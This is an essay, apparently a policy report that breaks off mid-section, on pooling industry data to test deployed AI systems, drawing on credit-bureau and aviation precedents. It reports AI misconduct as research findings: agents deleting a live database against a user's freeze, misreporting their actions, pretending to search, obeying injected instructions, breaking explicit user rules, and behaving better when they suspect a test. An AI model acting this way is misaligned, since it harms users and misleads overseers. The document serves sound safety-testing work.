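# Pooled industry data for testing deployed AI systems: precedents and feasibility

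## What a shared pool of test data is and why one company's data may not be enough

A data pool is a common store to which competing organisations contribute data under agreed rules. Lenders pool repayment records, airlines pool safety reports, and some carmakers pool mileage and crash data. Most members would rather keep such records private, but they share them because no single firm's records contain enough information. A lender cannot see from its own records what a borrower owes elsewhere, and an airline may fly for years without encountering a fault that another airline has already found.

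In artificial intelligence (AI), the idea goes back at least to 2018, when Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The plan relied on companies and governments adding their own records. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that this shared system has not appeared in the way its founders hoped.

Any such pool has contributors, who supply the data; users, who draw on it to test a system or estimate a risk; and a custodian, an independent body that holds the data and controls who sees what. One company can be both contributor and user. In AI, the likely contributors are developers, which build the models, and deployers, which put them to use. Both are concerned with deployed systems, meaning AI systems in real use rather than under development.

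### What the pool could hold

The most familiar option is an incident corpus, a pool of reports on things that went wrong or nearly did. *Defining an “AI Incident”*, from the AI Incident Database, takes its terms from aviation, the usual model for these schemes, where a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident and one that burns them is an accident. An event that could have caused harm but did not is also called a near miss.

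An incident report can be used as a test only after someone rebuilds the situation it describes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for AI agents, which are programs in which a model decides what actions to take. In one of its cases, from July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the user had ordered a freeze on changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. Wang and colleagues built an offline copy of the situation in which an agent must fix a bug, and running the ordinary software tests wipes the live records. They also built a control that is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Code then checks the records for harm, since agents sometimes misreport what they did.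 Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

A rebuilt incident can be run in a test harness, which is software that feeds inputs to a system, records its behaviour and scores it. Wang and colleagues made 108 such tests from 253 public reports, at a cost of $3.28 each. They ran the tests on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, the harm occurred in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs.

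Converting incident reports into tests therefore takes few resources, and the main weakness is the reports themselves. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, and some tests produced the harm only after the builders restored a product detail that the report had left out. They could rebuild only the first step of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the rest depended on flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies the general cause as public databases' reliance on press coverage or voluntary submissions, which lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, all of which developers and deployers can collect. This is a fair argument for a pool that companies fill themselves rather than another collection of news stories.

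Even a good incident corpus cannot test for a mistake that nobody has reported. It also cannot show how often a known mistake happens in ordinary use, because each rebuilt incident is designed to expose the system to the hazard.

An evaluation corpus is a pool of test inputs, with a way of scoring the answers, that can be run against many systems without being rebuilt. Since every system faces the same inputs, their scores can be compared. But the inputs reflect somebody's guess about what matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Without some reason to think that the test inputs resemble real use, a clean score on them puts no upper bound on failures in real use. Kaur also cautions,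 it seems rightly, that these sets imitate attackers and so might still be close to real attacks. Nobody can check this because no large public collection of real attacks exists, though a pool could supply one.

Test inputs also tend to be recognisable as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, showed transcripts to OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 and asked it which ones came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that recognises or suspects that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) may behave better than it would with a customer.

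Deployment logs, which record what users asked a system and what it did, avoid most of this. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from which software had removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often it would occur after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, but some were far off. For example, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of GPT-5.4 using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and the actual figure was 35.2.

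Logs work less well for agents, because a harness must also imitate the files and websites the agent acted on. Logs also contain only what people have already asked, and they are the hardest material to obtain because companies hold the recent ones. When Williams and colleagues substituted WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The results were still informative, which suggests that a pool of logs could be useful without being complete or fully up to date.

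### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

If one developer reports forty incidents in a year and another reports ten, nobody can tell which system is safer without knowing how much people used each one. Exposure data are the counts of uses, flights or miles needed to convert incident counts into rates.

Driverless cars illustrate the difference between incident counts and incident rates, because California requires companies that test them to report both collisions and miles driven. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the number of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number per million miles drifted downwards. The downward trend was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the cars became safer, but the count alone would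 not have shown it at all. They also found that the database's monthly counts, which come from the press, barely correlated with the mandatory collision reports (0.123, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

Mandatory reporting does not fix this by itself. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Counts also depend on what is treated as a separate event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, can split a single event across several entries when news stories about it appear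 days or months apart.

A pool can collect exposure data, meaning how much each system is used, along with incidents. MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, did this for driver-assistance systems using mileage pooled from several carmakers. The right unit of exposure is less obvious for AI than miles are for cars. An agent session with hundreds of tool calls has far more chances to fail than a one-line question, and if members counted sessions differently, their incident rates would not be comparable.

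### How much data is enough

A company may have reviewed many sessions and found no failure of a given kind. What that proves depends on how many sessions it reviewed. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each session, and the sessions are independent, then the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

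because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Read the other way round, zero failures in *n* sessions means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disaster and might conclude too much from that.

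Showing that a failure happens less than once per million sessions therefore takes about three million reviewed sessions with no failures. If one failure is found among them, the requirement rises to roughly 4.7 million. If the reviewers, human or automated, catch only half of the failures, the number of sessions must double.

If six companies each have 500,000 sessions with no failures, each company alone can claim only that its failure rate is below six per million. Together they have three million sessions and can claim a rate below one per million. The pool is also more likely to catch the failure. If the true rate is one per million at every company, a single company has about a 39% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and the pool has a 95% chance.

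That sixfold gain assumes that the six systems fail at the same rate, which is probably false. The pooled figure limits only the average rate. Suppose that one company's system fails six times per million sessions and the other five never fail. The average is still one per million, and there is still a 5% chance that the whole pool contains no failures, so the pooled result cannot exclude this case at the chosen level of confidence. For customers of the bad system, the pooled result therefore guarantees only a limit of six per million, which that company's own data had already shown.

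The replications by Wang and colleagues give some idea of how alike AI systems are in practice. The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present, for four of the causes they distinguish.

| Cause of the harm | Tests | GPT-5.6-luna (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | V4-Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
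| Acting on the wrong file, account or amount | 10 | 21% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Trusting a malicious or altered tool | 13 | 49% | 73% | 62% | 62% | 67% |
| Obeying instructions in untrusted content | 43 | 7% | 9% | 0% | 22% | 28% |
| Breaking an explicit rule from the user | 8 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 23% | 30% |

The models pick the wrong target at nearly the same rate, so one developer's experience with that failure is a good guide for the rest. But OpenAI's two models never broke the rules, while the other three broke them in roughly a quarter of runs. These rule-breaking figures are rough because each model took only eight tests, three times each. Still, the value of a pool seems to vary by type of failure, and six deployers that all build on one developer's model would likely gain more than six developers with their own models.

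*Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) describes hierarchical methods for estimating failure rates for machinery, which let engineers use data from similar equipment without treating the equipment as identical. If these methods were applied to AI, the six companies' sessions would be worth between 500,000 and three million sessions to each member. The figure falls further when sessions within one company are similar. Under the standard correction that Kaur uses, three million sessions count as about 1.6 million if they come in families of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1.

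The discussion so far concerns known failures that testers are looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. Its method keeps a running upper limit on that chance and allows testing to stop once the limit falls below a chosen threshold. No fixed number of tests is enough for every system, because a system can have very many kinds of failure, each of them rare.

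### Why competitors hold back

Companies may not pool data voluntarily, even if pooling would help them all. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) explained why in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, two firms each spend money on security, and the information one firm shares also protects the other. If both must share, each can reach its former level of security for less money. But if each decides for itself, each does better by taking the other's information and withholding its own. Because of this free-rider problem, the firms share little and spend too little on security. One common remedy is reciprocity, the rule that a member may draw from the pool only the kind of data it contributes.

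The US food industry's centre for sharing information on cyberattacks closed because its members did not share enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015).

A firm that shares its data may also lose its competitive edge, because rivals get for free lessons that can be expensive to learn. A firm may even gain customers when a rival fails, which gives it a motive to withhold data that could help the rival. Gordon and colleagues left that motive out of their model, and free riding still appeared. The Congressional Research Service notes that firms with similar products and technology have the most to learn from each other but are also the most likely to be direct competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI industry, which gives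 developers some reason to share. But a developer that cuts corners keeps the savings, while others bear most of the harm.

McGregor gives more weight to lawsuits. A person suing for damages must establish a harm, so a plaintiff's lawyer would demand a company's candid account of what its system did wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending, which probably discouraged companies from writing such accounts. Many companies instead keep what McGregor calls incident analogues, such as user complaints and bug reports, which record much of the same information without using the word "harm".

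Companies also fear embarrassment, since one that admits a failure may lose customers or see its share price fall. The Congressional Research Service found some evidence that firms exaggerate these dangers, but thought the fear might still be the main thing that stops them from sharing.

Even companies that want to share face three further obstacles. The first is antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the prospect of an investigation can deter AI developers from sharing even where the law would allow it. The second is privacy, mainly for deployment logs, which contain what people typed and may identify them even without their names. Third, a developer that has seen the questions in a shared test can train its model on them and raise its score without making the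 system safer.

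## Credit bureaus: lenders that share repayment records

Lenders face all of these obstacles, yet in many countries they have pooled repayment records for decades. A company called a credit bureau holds the records as custodian, and the lenders are both contributors and users. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate the business in the UK and are the largest bureaus in the US.

### How a bureau works

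Lenders typically send the bureau an update on each account every month. The FCA's *Credit Information Market Study* (2026), a consultation paper from the UK's financial regulator, lists the usual contents, which include the customer's name, address and date of birth, the type of account, the balance and credit limit, the payments due and made, and any default. Records of loans in good order are known as positive data, and records of arrears and defaults as negative data. US lenders send these updates in a standard electronic format called Metro 2. The bureaus' trade association, the CDIA, says in *Metro 2® Format for Credit Reporting* that the industry adopted the format to help lenders meet their legal duty to correct and update what they send.

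The bureau then matches each record to a person. This is hard because the same customer may have an old address at one lender and a different surname at another. A wrong match puts one person's debts in another person's file. When someone applies for a loan, the lender requests that person's report, which shows their accounts at every lender that contributes to the bureau.

Pooled records also let analysts build and test scoring models, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default. An analyst takes a large set of files as they stood on some past date, checks which borrowers fell behind over the following year or two, and fits a formula that predicts this from the earlier files. To test the formula, the analyst applies it to other files from the same date and compares the predicted defaults with the real ones. Anyone with access can test a rival formula on the same files. This makes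 the pool something like an evaluation corpus, and nobody has to write the answers because the later repayment records contain them.

Some lenders prefer to do this work themselves. The UK government's *CCDS Post Implementation Review 2024* (2024), which covers a scheme for sharing records of business loans, notes that lenders wanted the underlying data so they would not have to rely on the bureaus' models and judgement.

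### Why rivals join

A lender knows much less about new applicants than about its existing customers. Suppose a bank lends $1,000 to each of 100 new customers, of whom 90 will repay and ten will pay nothing. Ignoring its other costs, the bank must collect $1,111 from each of the 90 to break even, which means charging 11% interest. If half of the reliable borrowers decline loans at that rate, the break-even rate rises to 22%. Economists call it adverse selection when the interest needed to cover defaults drives away reliable borrowers. A shared record of who has defaulted elsewhere lets the bank turn down the ten and charge the others much less.

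The record also changes how borrowers behave. *Credit Information Sharing Mechanisms in Mexico* (2001) explains that people who know an institution is monitoring their repayments have more reason to keep paying.

But sharing also reduces what a lender can earn from its reliable customers. Without shared records, a second bank cannot easily tell a reliable customer from the unreliable ones other banks have rejected, so it quotes a high rate. The first bank can therefore overcharge its good customers a little without losing them. Once it reports their good records, rivals can make them better offers.

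Whether a lender gains overall depends on which of the two effects is larger. Suppose a bank has 1,000 good customers who each pay $20 a year more than they would if rivals knew their records. Keeping those records secret is worth up to $20,000 a year to the bank. If it also lends to 200 newcomers a year, and 10% of them default at a cost of $1,000 each, shared records that identified every defaulter in advance would save it $20,000 a year. The bank would then have no reason to prefer either option, but with more newcomers it would want to join.

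*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) presents a model in which lenders decide whether to share information about borrowers. It predicts that lenders are more willing to share when borrowers move around more and differ more from one another, when the credit market is larger, and when information technology is better. Fear of new competitors makes them less willing, presumably because a newcomer could use the pool to pick out their best customers. The model also predicts that sharing increases total lending when adverse selection is bad enough to have driven safe borrowers away.

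Where lenders do not share repayment records voluntarily, a government can set up a public register, usually run by the central bank, and require them to report to it. *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, a later cross-country comparison by Jappelli and Pagano, found that such registers are more common where private bureaus have not arisen and the law protects creditors poorly. It also found that banks lend more, and proxies for default are lower, in countries where lenders share information through either a private bureau or a public register.

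That last point is disputed. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) cites later cross-country work, including Djankov, McLiesh and Shleifer's 2007 study of 129 countries, in which public registers seem to increase lending less than private bureaus do. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence, since a country with good courts and honest accounting may have both more lending and more information sharing.

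*Adverse Selection, Moral Hazard, and Credit Information Systems* (2007) provides more convincing evidence because it combined a natural experiment with a field experiment to separate the effects of a bureau. Screening borrowers through the bureau reduced late payment and default. Lenders then quickly offered more credit to the borrowers who passed, and the larger loans caused new repayment problems. The net effect was still positive, but lenders gave up some of the benefit by taking more risk.

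Lenders continue to defend the arrangement. Martin (2026), in *Comprehensive credit reporting lifts approval rates, Arca submission finds*, reports that in July 2026 Arca, an Australian industry body, told the country's competition regulator that fuller credit reporting raises approval rates and increases competition. This is industry advocacy, though interestingly, incumbent lenders now present more competition as a benefit.

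### Reciprocity and how lenders enforce it

Bureaus rely on reciprocity to deter free riders. Under the UK's *Principles of Reciprocity* (2018), lenders generally see data at the level of detail they share, and they should contribute all the data they have at that level. A lender that supplies full repayment histories can see full histories, while one that supplies only defaults mostly sees defaults. There are exceptions; for example, banks that share only defaults can also see arrears.

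The rules also deal with poaching, which is the main thing a contributor has to fear. Members may not use shared data to find new prospects or to target the customers of another specific member. A lender that is planning a mailing may use a warning flag to remove risky people from its list, but it may not search the pool for good payers to add. When a customer applies for a credit card, the lender may look at the raw records to judge the risk, but may not use them to design a balance-transfer offer aimed at the customer's card with a rival. (A European court ruling on a Spanish credit register, covered later with antitrust law, considered when such exchanges harm competition.)

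The Steering Committee on Reciprocity, made up of trade associations and bureaus, wrote and administers the principles. It has no powers of its own, so it relies on contracts for enforcement. Each bureau must include the principles in its agreements with lenders, along with a right to audit how lenders handle the data. Each lender names a compliance officer, and its chief executive or another senior officer must periodically confirm that it complies.

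If someone complains about a lender, the committee's chair asks the lender for a written reply within 28 days. An unresolved complaint goes to a full meeting. If that fails, the lender's chief executive receives a letter and has 14 days to respond, and then the complaint goes to mediation. The committee asks the bureau to enforce its contract only if all these steps fail. The process is slow and polite, and it probably works mainly because lenders need the data too much to risk losing access.

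The bureaus also compete with each other, so the principles allow a bureau to present a proposed new use of the shared data to the committee without the other bureaus in the room. If the committee issues a policy recommendation as a result, the other bureaus hear of it after six months. The delay gives the bureau that proposed the use a head start, so it has less reason to avoid consulting the committee.

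One weakness of reciprocity is that a new lender, or one that sells a different product, may have no matching records to offer. The UK government's review says the rules in theory allowed for lenders that were unable, rather than unwilling, to supply matching records. The government nonetheless made sharing compulsory for business loans.

The other weakness is that a lender can satisfy the rule at one bureau without reporting to the others. The FCA found significant differences in the data the three large UK bureaus hold, and some newer types of lender report to only one or two of them. A lender that consults the wrong bureau may therefore miss a debt. In February 2026 the FCA proposed that a lender sharing data on an agreement with one designated bureau must share all its data on that agreement with every designated bureau, at least monthly.

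The FCA considered making every lender report, but judged the cost disproportionate for the roughly 1,150 firms this would have added, which hold few agreements and currently share no data. It estimated that an approach like the one it chose would still cover about 98% of the agreements that a universal requirement would cover. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on approach to implementing remedies*, lenders would have 12 months to comply after the final policy statement, and first-time contributors would have six more.

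The FCA expects few lenders to stop sharing data to escape the new duty, because the data they would lose is too valuable to them. In other industries too, a duty that firms can escape by leaving a data pool can only work if they already value the pool.

### How contributors game the pool

Reciprocity ensures that a lender sends something, but the lender may still leave out whatever would help its rivals most. US lenders can choose whether to report some items, including the amount a borrower actually paid each month, as distinct from the amount due. Compliance Services Group, summarising research by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, reports that between 2012 and 2020 lenders supplied this figure increasingly often for mortgages, car loans and student loans, while card companies supplied it much less often. A likely reason is that actual payments reveal which cardholders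 carry a balance from month to month and pay interest on it, the customers rivals would most like to find.

Lenders may also misreport. Giannetti and colleagues found good evidence of this in Argentina, where the central bank runs a public register of loans to firms and entrepreneurs. Lenders report a rating for each borrower, from 1 (best) to 5. Ratings of 3 and worse depend largely on how late the borrower's payments are, but the choice between 1 and 2 is up to the lender. That choice was informative. In their sample, 3.6% of borrowers rated 1 defaulted within six months, compared with 21% of those rated 2.

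Until 1998 the central bank passed on ratings only for borrowers who owed more than $200,000 in total or were in default, because distributing more data on magnetic tape cost too much. In April 1998 it announced it would switch to CD-ROMs and include everyone, which added about 540,000 borrowers. The change took effect in July, so for three months banks knew that rivals would soon see their ratings of smaller borrowers but could not yet see their rivals' ratings. Any unusual changes in those months could not have come from learning other banks' ratings.

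Giannetti and colleagues compared borrowers who owed $150,000 to $200,000, whose ratings were about to become visible to rival lenders, with borrowers who owed $200,000 to $250,000, whose ratings were already visible. They expected banks to skew some ratings upward and others downward.

They first examined borrowers with a rating of 1 and only one lender, the customers a bank most wants to hide. During the three months, banks were about 3 percentage points more likely to downgrade these borrowers than similar ones above the threshold, a large increase given the usual downgrade rate of 1.6%. The increase came entirely from local banks, which have the most private information about their customers.

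Banks had the opposite incentive when a borrower had a rating of 2 and several lenders. If the other lenders saw the poor rating, they might withdraw their loans and push the borrower into default, and the bank that had reported honestly would lose money too. Banks were 8.9 percentage points more likely to upgrade these borrowers than similar borrowers above the threshold, compared with a usual upgrade rate of 19%.

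Argentina was heading into a recession, but that would not explain why banks upgraded one group while they downgraded the other, even if smaller borrowers were hurt first. A recession should also have pushed more borrowers from a rating of 1 into the default grades, and Giannetti and colleagues found no such increase. The unusual downgrades stopped once the ratings were public. The downgrade estimate still calls for caution because it rests on a small number of firms. Only 389 borrowers fell below the threshold, and by the paper's counts roughly 134 of them had a single lender.

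The manipulation made the pool less useful. Default rates for borrowers rated 1 and 2 moved closer together, so other lenders learned less from the ratings. The wider register helped some top-rated firms borrow from foreign banks, but firms whose bank had marked them down became more dependent on local banks, so the misreporting apparently had its intended effect.

The banks altered the rating that depended on their own opinion but not the ones that depended on missed payments, which the central bank could check.

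### Errors, leaks and the right to a correction

Most people in a credit bureau's files did not ask to be there. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2023) uses this to explain why legal protection matters so much in this market. People cannot withdraw their repayment history from a bureau the way they can leave a bank they dislike.

The best-known measurement of errors comes from a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study that Congress ordered. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described the method to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. The researchers recruited 1,001 randomly selected people and went through their reports from all three bureaus with them, 2,968 in total. Anyone who spotted an error that might matter could dispute it through the normal legal process. The researchers then obtained new reports and recalculated the credit scores.

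| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possibly important error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed as a result | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | about 50 | 5% |

The last row matters most because the people in it had probably been paying more for loans than they should. Only about one person in 250 had errors large enough to change their score by more than 100 points.

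The study counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed anything, but a bureau might change a correct entry or refuse to change a wrong one. Participants also had little reason to dispute a mistake in their favour, such as a missing debt. The study is therefore a better guide to how often the pool harms borrowers than to how often it misleads lenders.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main US law on credit reporting, places duties on bureaus, the lenders that supply them and the companies that use their reports. As Mithal explained, bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to achieve the "maximum possible accuracy" and must let people dispute what is in their files. A lender that discovers it sent something wrong must promptly tell the bureau and correct it. A company that turns someone down because of a report must tell them so and explain how to get a free copy and challenge it.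 This last duty is well designed, since it alerts people to a possible error just after they have been turned down.

The FTC has also penalised contributors. It obtained a $2.5 million judgment against Asset Acceptance, a company that buys old debts, partly over allegations that it sent bureaus information it had reason to believe was wrong.

People are still dissatisfied with credit reporting despite having the right to correct their records. According to Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025), credit reporting rose from 46% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2016 to over 90% in 2024. The share of complaints doesn't measure the error rate, but the increase is hard to interpret as a sign of success.

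Any central store of credit records is also a target for theft, because matching records to individuals makes them useful to thieves as well as lenders. In 2017 intruders broke into Equifax through a flaw in its web software for which a fix had been available for about two months. They stayed until late July and took data on about 147 million people, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Most of the victims had never chosen to deal with the company. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with US regulators and states.

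### What carries over to AI

Credit bureaus work partly because missed payments are unusually easy to record. Two lenders would describe the same one in the same way, an outsider can check it against the account, and the lender learns of it without having to look for it. Some AI failures are almost as easy to record. If an agent deletes a customer's database or pays the wrong supplier, the system's records can prove it. But people can disagree about whether a chatbot's medical advice was dangerously misleading, and the company may never learn of the problem.

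The Argentine evidence suggests that an AI pool should treat developers' judgments differently from their records of what a system did. A developer's grade for an incident's severity resembles the choice between a rating of 1 and 2, and concerns about rivals, customers or regulators would give the developer reasons to distort it. Members could instead submit the actions the system took and let the custodian grade them. They could still leave out incidents, as the card companies left out payments.

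Reciprocity is also harder to apply to AI incident reports. A credit bureau can easily see whether a lender has contributed its share, because one month of repayment history is about as useful as another. An incident report may contain full activity logs or a single vague paragraph, so an AI pool would need to define levels of detail before it could match what members receive to what they give. The ban on poaching would be easier to adapt, as a rule against using a rival's reported failures in sales pitches.

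Lenders also have the advantage of often dealing with the same borrower, so a default at one bank gives the next bank direct evidence about that person. The closest parallel in AI is a group of deployers that build on the same model. The model's developer would then be in the borrower's position and would need something like the borrower's right to dispute a record, because a deployer could easily blame the model for a fault in its own software.

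Finally, a lender consults the bureau every time it considers an application, and the money saved by avoiding one default covers the cost of a lot of reporting. An AI company would consult a pool of failure records far less often, and could rarely identify which failures the records had helped it avoid.

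## Aviation safety reporting and pooled flight data

Aviation has the same difficulty identifying what its shared records have prevented, because there is no record of a crash that didn't happen. In the US, pilots and airlines share records through two systems that people often confuse. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by NASA, collects written accounts from individuals, mostly pilots, and relies on their willingness to admit mistakes. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) collects flight-recorder data and staff reports from airlines that agree to share them. Its custodian is MITRE, which has a similar role for carmakers.

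### Reports from individuals

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces ASRS to a crash in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514, on approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

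The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975, and within a year NASA was running its successor. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's reason for the change, which was that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The FAA provides funding and the immunity, and NASA handles the reports.

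Anyone in aviation can file a safety report with NASA. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, which included 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general aviation pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants, and 266 from air traffic controllers.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, decide how urgent it is and group it with any others about the same event. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. The staff then return the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, remove any other identifying details from the account, and destroy the original. Removing or altering details so that records no longer point to a person or company is called de-identification. Reports that the analysts select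 for detailed study go into a searchable public database.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having filed a report, which can protect the pilot from punishment. The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentionally breaking an aviation rule if they report it to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. This is a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects stated conduct from penalty. It does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows the pilot is unqualified, and it is not available to anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record that a violation occurred, but it waives the punishment on the theory that someone who files a report has a constructive attitude and is less likely to offend again.

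In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, commercial pilot Gabriel Accascina describes mishearing a controller. Another radio call blocked part of the message, so Accascina heard permission to enter restricted airspace when the controller had said to stay out. The mistake had no consequences, but another pilot could make the same one with an aircraft in the way. Without the immunity, a pilot in that position would have good reason not to report it.

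If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, but it has no power to order a fix. A 2023 alert concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standard, but agreed to enlarge the painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. In another case, the pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction. Most of the published examples involve similarly mundane problems with inexpensive fixes.

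ASRS now usually receives over 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts from these reports, at a rate of roughly one for every 600 reports from 2014 to 2023. Any other value comes from the database, research studies and a monthly newsletter that retells selected incidents for other pilots. NASA says the reports had considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight.

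### Flight data from airlines

ASIAS began in October 2007 with seven airlines. According to ASIAS, over 220 operators have now signed agreements to take part, including some that fly helicopters and private aircraft.

The airlines contribute two main kinds of data. One is flight-recorder data from ordinary flights, which can show, for instance, that a crew approached a runway too fast. The other is reports that employees file through their airline's safety programme. MITRE can combine these with the FAA's radar data, weather records and other sources. *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), from the business aviation trade association NBAA, describes MITRE, a not-for-profit company, as a trusted third party and says the FAA funds the work.

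In return, members receive studies and, since 2010, benchmarks that compare each airline with a de-identified industry average. Suppose an airline's crews get ten terrain warnings per 10,000 landings at a certain airport. If the average for other airlines is two, the airline should look at its own training. If the average is also ten, the problem probably lies with the airport or the approach procedure, and retraining the airline's pilots will not solve it. The airline cannot distinguish these cases using only its own data. NBAA's *safety data sharing* adds that many operators do not fly enough to understand their own risks without pooled data.

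The airlines shared their data with MITRE in stages. Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, described an early design in which the data sat on separate private servers and analysts ran queries across them. This is a form of federated analysis, which runs a computation where each member's data is stored and combines only the results. The members did not agree to let analysts link records from different sources for the same flight until 2015. A prototype followed in 2016, and in 2021 the linked data enabled a study of abnormalities in the radio signals that guide aircraft to a runway. An AI pool might likewise start with queries that leave the logs where they are, though ASIAS took eight years to move from such queries to linked records.

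According to an older ASIAS description of the scheme, an executive board with members from government and industry had to authorise each type of analysis, so an airline could not simply commission a study of a rival. The board has since grown into the US Aviation Safety Team, which has one chair from industry and one from government and covers several aviation safety groups.

ASIAS promised its members that sensitive data would be used only to advance safety, which rules out using it to punish an airline or win its customers. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies formed in 1997, had already agreed that airlines would not compete on safety. James Higgins, a professor of aviation, notes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that airlines do not advertise themselves as safer than their rivals.

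### How the law keeps the data private

Anyone can request the FAA's records under the Freedom of Information Act, so promises from members would not be enough on their own. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* therefore bars the FAA from disclosing safety information that people provide voluntarily, if the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage them from providing more and that the information helps it do its job. The FAA must first issue an order explaining why a given type of information qualifies.

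PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44735* summarises a separate provision that protects material from named programmes. It covers flight-recorder data, employees' safety reports and analyses based on them, including those from ASIAS. Removing everything likely to identify the source ends the protection, so the FAA can publish general findings. The provision does not affect the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents.

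The newest order, from 28 October 2026, protects information shared through the US Aviation Safety Team, including risk assessments, meeting records and details of whether members have adopted recommended fixes, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). The protection can last indefinitely, but it excludes possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct and substance abuse. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) justifies the protection on the grounds that joining the team and carrying out its recommendations are voluntary, so members who feared publicity could stop contributing.

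These rules limit what government agencies may reveal. They would do less about the lawsuits that McGregor thinks discourage AI companies from sharing.

### How pooled data changed an approach at Denver

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Flight recorders capture these instructions, so ASIAS can count them across many airlines. At Denver, aircraft approaching runway 16R were triggering TCAS alarms because of aircraft approaching runway 16L.

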